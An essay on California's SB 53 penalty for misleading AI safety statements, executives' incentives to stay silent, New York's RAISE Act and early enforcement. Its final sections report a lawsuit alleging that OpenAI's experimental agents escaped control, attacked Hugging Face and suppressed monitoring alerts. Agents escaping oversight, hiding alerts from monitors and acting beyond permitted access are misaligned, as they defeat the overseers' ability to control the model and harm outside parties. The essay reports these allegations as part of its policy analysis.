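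Suppose an executive says, "Our tests show that this model can't help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen," when the company's tests showed that it could. The remark is about the company's own model and one of the dangers in the statute, and almost any listener would consider it important. If she knew the results, the exception wouldn't protect her. If nobody had told her, she may have spoken in good faith, but a court could still ask whether it was reasonable to give such an assurance without checking. It might also attribute the safety team's knowledge to the company.

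Evidence of insincerity is easier to obtain under SB 53 than it usually is for critics. The law protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report violations to the attorney general, who can also demand documents. A company that blacks out part of a required publication must keep the full version for five years.

*"We would stop training if our tests showed that it could."* Suppose the tests later show that it could, and the company keeps training. The clause covers the remark because it concerns how the company manages catastrophic risk, but a plan she sincerely held doesn't become a false statement because the company later dropped it. The exception also depends on the circumstances in which she spoke. The state would need to show more, for example that the company had already decided to keep training when she gave the interview.

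The same sentence has more legal force in the company's published framework. A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces the same maximum fine as one that makes a misleading statement. It can change the framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. In effect, California has written a version of the explanation standard into law for formal policies but not for podcasts, although a developer can explain a change after making it.

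### Is silence the safest course?

Soon after Newsom signed the bill, tlevin summarised it on LessWrong in *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. One commenter objected that AI companies have an incentive to avoid discussing catastrophic risk, because a court might find their statements misleading. When someone pointed to the exception and guessed that bad faith would be hard to prove, the commenter replied that saying nothing in interviews or posts was probably still safer.

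The clause does give executives a reason to say less, because it penalises some statements but never a refusal to give an interview. The exception reduces the risk of speaking but can't remove it, because an executive who wins in court has still been through an investigation.

The fine alone is unlikely to silence honest executives or to deter valuable lies. An earlier invented example supposed that leaks expose 20% of insincere speakers and that critics wrongly accuse 2% of sincere ones. If every accusation led to the maximum fine, the expected fine would be $200,000 for a lie and $20,000 for an honest remark. Neither would matter much to a company with over $500 million in revenue. The total could grow if a court counted each repetition separately, since a claim made in 20 interviews might then cost $20 million. Most companies would probably worry more about bad publicity than about the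 fine.

The commenter also thought the problem would get worse when executives wanted to contradict prevailing opinion, and gave COVID-19 as a comparison. This part of the argument is more troubling, because a judge deciding whether a statement was reasonable may look at what most experts believed at the time, which gives less protection to an executive who has noticed something those experts missed.

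tlevin answered that this would be a problem if the clause stood alone, but that SB 53 also requires companies to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. Large developers must indeed publish those summaries when they release a new frontier model, along with the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can't avoid the subject altogether. Anthropic made a related argument in its letter supporting the bill, which said that without such a law, companies might "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs" in order to compete. If every large company has to publish, none of them gains an advantage by keeping quiet.

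However, the final law requires companies to disclose less than the July version would have. That version would have made them publish their reasons for releasing a model and their assessments of the risks from using models internally. Under the final law, companies don't have to give their reasons, and they send summaries of the internal assessments confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They can also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets and security. The committee notes that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures, so a company could probably comply with a fairly vague framework. Developers below the revenue threshold don't have to publish risk assessments, although they don't face the fine either.

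The commenter's last point was that none of these duties apply to podcasts and blog posts, so the incentive to stay silent there remains. The commenter is right about the statute and has identified a real gap. Readers can't learn from a summary of test results how likely the chief executive thinks a disaster is, or what she would do if a rival were three months ahead.

Under California's penalty for misleading statements, executives take the most legal risk when they make factual claims about their company's tests and safeguards, and the least when they give sincere estimates and plans. Large developers have to summarise their tests and safeguards publicly anyway, so listeners lose little information about the tests if executives repeat the published summary in interviews. Listeners lose more if lawyers apply the same caution to everything executives say about danger, but the wording of the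 statute gives lawyers little reason to do so.

By the end of the exchange, the two nearly agreed. The commenter explained that he had meant to identify one harmful incentive, not to claim that the law as a whole would make companies say less. tlevin thought the penalty was beneficial on balance if companies had to disclose enough detail, which would depend on how the state implemented the law.

### New York

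New York's RAISE Act also requires safety frameworks and incident reports. When the California committee compared it with SB 53 in September 2025, the New York bill was awaiting the governor's decision. It then allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation of the transparency requirements and up to $30 million for repeated ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after agreeing to amendments that lowered those limits to $1 million and $3 million. When the Act takes effect in January 2027, the maximum fine for a first violation will be the same in both states.

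The committee's comparison covers penalties, reporting deadlines and a few other differences, but not false statements, so it doesn't establish whether New York has an equivalent clause. For an executive, the most important details of any such clause would be whether it covers interviews or only the documents that the law requires, and whether the state must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. A podcast reaches both states, so a cautious lawyer will advise an executive to follow the stricter rule.

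### The first year

No fine or court ruling under California's false-statement clause had been publicly reported by December 2026. The first prominent complaint under SB 53 came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without following its own safety framework. Fortune (2026) quotes the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, as saying that the law requires companies only to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing state law, but no public action on the complaint seems to have followed. The complaint was about how OpenAI released the model rather than anything said in an interview.

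Enforcement is difficult partly because the state has no routine way to check companies' claims. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an AI policy group, points out that the attorney general has to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. The July version of the bill would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

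California's November lawsuit against OpenAI comes closer to the subject. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public before its agents attacked Hugging Face. It alleges that OpenAI "assured the public" that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. That assurance closely resembles the one in the pathogen example. But the complaint's front page cites California's general ban on unfair competition and its public nuisance statute, not SB 53.

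California may have sued under older laws rather than SB 53 because of the remedies. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines. The older laws also don't require the state to show that a statement concerned a risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has found.

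SB 53 expressly leaves duties under other laws in place, so its good-faith exception doesn't protect a company from a suit like this one. But companies already faced that risk before SB 53, so the new clause increased the risk of speaking less than the LessWrong exchange might suggest.

Nobody seems to have measured whether companies changed how they talk about risk after January 2026. The obvious examples suggest they didn't go quiet. Amodei published his longest warnings, a dated forecast and a conditional plan during the law's first 11 months. That doesn't prove the clause had no effect, because the Hugging Face attack gave every executive a reason to talk about danger. A better test would compare interviews from before and after the law took effect, at companies above and below the revenue threshold.

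Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. The company proposed monitoring models for serious incidents during training and testing. If OpenAI had found the clause oppressive, it might have asked for a narrower one, although making that request a few weeks after the attack would have been awkward.

The lawsuit may give executives a stronger reason for caution than the clause does. The Associated Press reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including its admission that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. OpenAI might have been able to keep some of this confidential, because SB 53 exempts incident reports to the state from public-records requests. Other companies could conclude that they should publish less. But a company that says less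 in public may still have to answer a subpoena, and Bonta also complains that nobody knows the full extent of the problem because OpenAI hasn't answered his office's "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).
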